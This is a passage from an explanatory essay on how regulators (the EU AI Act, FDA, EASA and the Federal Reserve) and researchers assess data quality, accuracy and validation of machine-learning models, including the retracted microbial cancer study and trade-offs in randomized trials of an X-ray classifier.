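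The European Union's AI Act has the most specific rules about data. They apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices and hiring software. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Developers must also examine where the data came from, how people labelled them, what the data are assumed to measure, and any likely biases or gaps. The article sets no maximum share of wrong labels. A separate article lets developers use sensitive information, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if no other data will do, provided they delete it afterwards.

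Article 15 covers the finished system. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for* explains that a system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout its life, and that the developer must declare the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. A declared figure helps a buyer, but how much depends largely on the metric, as the sepsis model's results at Tufts showed.

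None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed removing medical devices from the Act's direct scope, but legislators rejected that in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. But by August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal protection, and it may limit the Act's duties there.

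If a type of system is already on the market when the rules take effect, it does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. This gives a company a reason to release its X-ray classifier before August 2028 and then leave it unchanged, even if retraining would improve it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has tried to make such updates easier. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its original application. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan sets out what the manufacturer will modify and how it will assess each modification. After approval, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The X-ray company might plan to retrain its model every year on images from the same scanner types and release each new version only if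 it meets both targets on new patients. Extending the model to children would need a new application.

The FDA's broader guidance on the whole life of AI devices was still a draft in April 2026, when MedTech Dive reported that the agency planned to finalise it. According to the same report, training data should reflect the device's intended patients. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* adds that the FDA expects developers to validate performance across representative populations and to monitor for drift after release.

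The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term *learning assurance* for planned, systematic steps to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs and generalises well enough. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes EASA's concept paper as the agency's first usable guidance for safety-related machine learning that assists a human. The EU's AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly, because the European Commission has to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

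In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It is aimed mainly at US banks with over $30 billion in assets. Validation consists of checking the model's design and assumptions, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it in use. A bank normally validates a model before using it, but may use it sooner if the need is urgent and the bank limits or closely monitors its use. The guidance isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

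SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are too new and change too quickly. It covers a bank's credit-scoring model, for example, but not an agent that pays invoices. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about generative and agentic systems.

| Authority | Data | Measured performance | Process | Monitoring | Left to judgement |
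|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Detailed duties | Developer declares accuracy; no general minimum | Data governance | Accuracy must last throughout the system's life | What is "sufficiently representative" or "appropriate" |
| FDA | Should reflect intended patients | Validation across populations | Agreed plan for changes | Expected, including for drift | Which changes and tests to put in the plan |
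| EASA | Part of learning assurance | Must reach a specified level | Main focus | Part of the wider safety assessment | The level suited to each use |
| Federal Reserve | Quality and relevance | Comparison with real outcomes | Independent challenge, documentation | Ongoing | Thresholds, methods and frequency |

No single error rate would suit both a sepsis alarm and a credit score, so general rules can reasonably leave the rate unspecified. But someone then has to justify a rate for each use, as with data quality under ISO/IEC 5259.

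### Earning trust as medicines do

Doctors prescribe many drugs without fully understanding how they work. The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that testing allows medicine to manage this ignorance, and that it could do the same for machine learning. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) develops the comparison.

Ratti and Zuchowski point out that a molecule is not a treatment by itself. Over a series of trials, researchers work out the dose, the timing, which patients benefit and which outcomes improve, and they drop candidates that fail. A doctor can then check whether a new patient falls within those limits. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to assemble the same kind of information about a model, and they call this collection a *learning ensemble*. It covers the conditions under which the model should work (including its data, equipment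 and users), its measured performance, and what people will use its output for.

It is easy to neglect what a model will be used for. One well-known model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as unlikely to die, which matched the records because hospitals had treated such patients aggressively. But a hospital deciding whom to treat first needs to know the risk without treatment. Using the model for that decision would have given some of the most vulnerable patients low priority.

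Ratti and Zuchowski's main example of a failure is a 2020 study that claimed to identify cancers from traces of microbes. The researchers used DNA data from a large public collection of tumours. About 7% of the DNA fragments did not match the standard human genome, so the researchers treated them as non-human and compared them with a database of microbes. A model trained on the results distinguished tumours from normal tissue with 95% to 100% accuracy across 32 types of cancer.

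In 2023 Gihawi and colleagues showed that the result was wrong. Many of the "microbial" fragments were human. Tumour DNA contains many mutations, so some of it doesn't match the standard human genome, and databases of microbes are known to contain mislabelled human sequences. Gihawi and colleagues also found that a later data-preparation step had given each cancer type an artificial signal. This leakage explains how the model could score so well without real microbes to detect. *Nature* retracted the study in 2024.

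Ratti and Zuchowski argue that information about the data could have raised doubts earlier. Knowledge of biology could have done so too, because some of the microbes the model relied on had never been reported in humans, and some live only in extreme environments. These clues are easier to see in hindsight, and documentation alone would not have resolved the doubts, because the critics had to reanalyse the DNA. But the case shows why a reviewer needs to understand the subject as well as the statistics.

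One weakness of the comparison with medicine is that a drug remains the same molecule for decades, while a company may retrain its model every year. Ratti and Zuchowski also explain what kinds of information make a model more trustworthy, but not how much is enough.

### For and against randomized trials

A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the model and compares their outcomes. The main argument for a trial is that accurate predictions may not help anyone. Mukundan and colleagues stress that claims about accuracy need different evidence from claims about the effect of acting on the scores. In the X-ray example, only 376 of the 2,158 alarms (17%) were true. Each false alarm moves someone to the front of the queue and makes other patients wait longer, including some with different emergencies. A trial can show whether patients as a whole benefit, unlike a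 test of the classifier on old X-rays.

The main argument against trials is that they are slow. Suppose untreated patients wait 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 60 minutes. A trial needs about 250 such patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 45 minutes. To have the same chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 2% to 1.5%, a trial needs about 10,800 in each group. If one X-ray in 100 shows an untreated collapse, the first trial needs about 50,000 X-rays and the second about 2.2 million. A hospital group that takes 500,000 emergency chest X-rays a year would need over four years for the second trial, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

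The trial is also difficult to design. If the hospital randomizes individual patients, moving one forward in the queue delays patients in the other group, which distorts the comparison. It can randomize whole days instead, but then it needs more patients, because those who arrive on the same day share the same staff and queue. The result may not apply to a hospital where radiologists are less busy. Some people consider withholding a warning unethical, though nobody knows before the trial whether the warnings do more good than harm.

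These objections are strongest against demanding a full trial for every model and every update. An office that sorts post doesn't need one because it can correct its mistakes easily. For the X-ray classifier, a sensible compromise is to run it silently first, then hold a short trial that measures waiting times for all emergency patients, and track deaths through monitoring. The hospital would have to repeat the trial if an update changed many of the flags or if staff began to use them differently, for example if they stopped reading unflagged X-rays on the same day.
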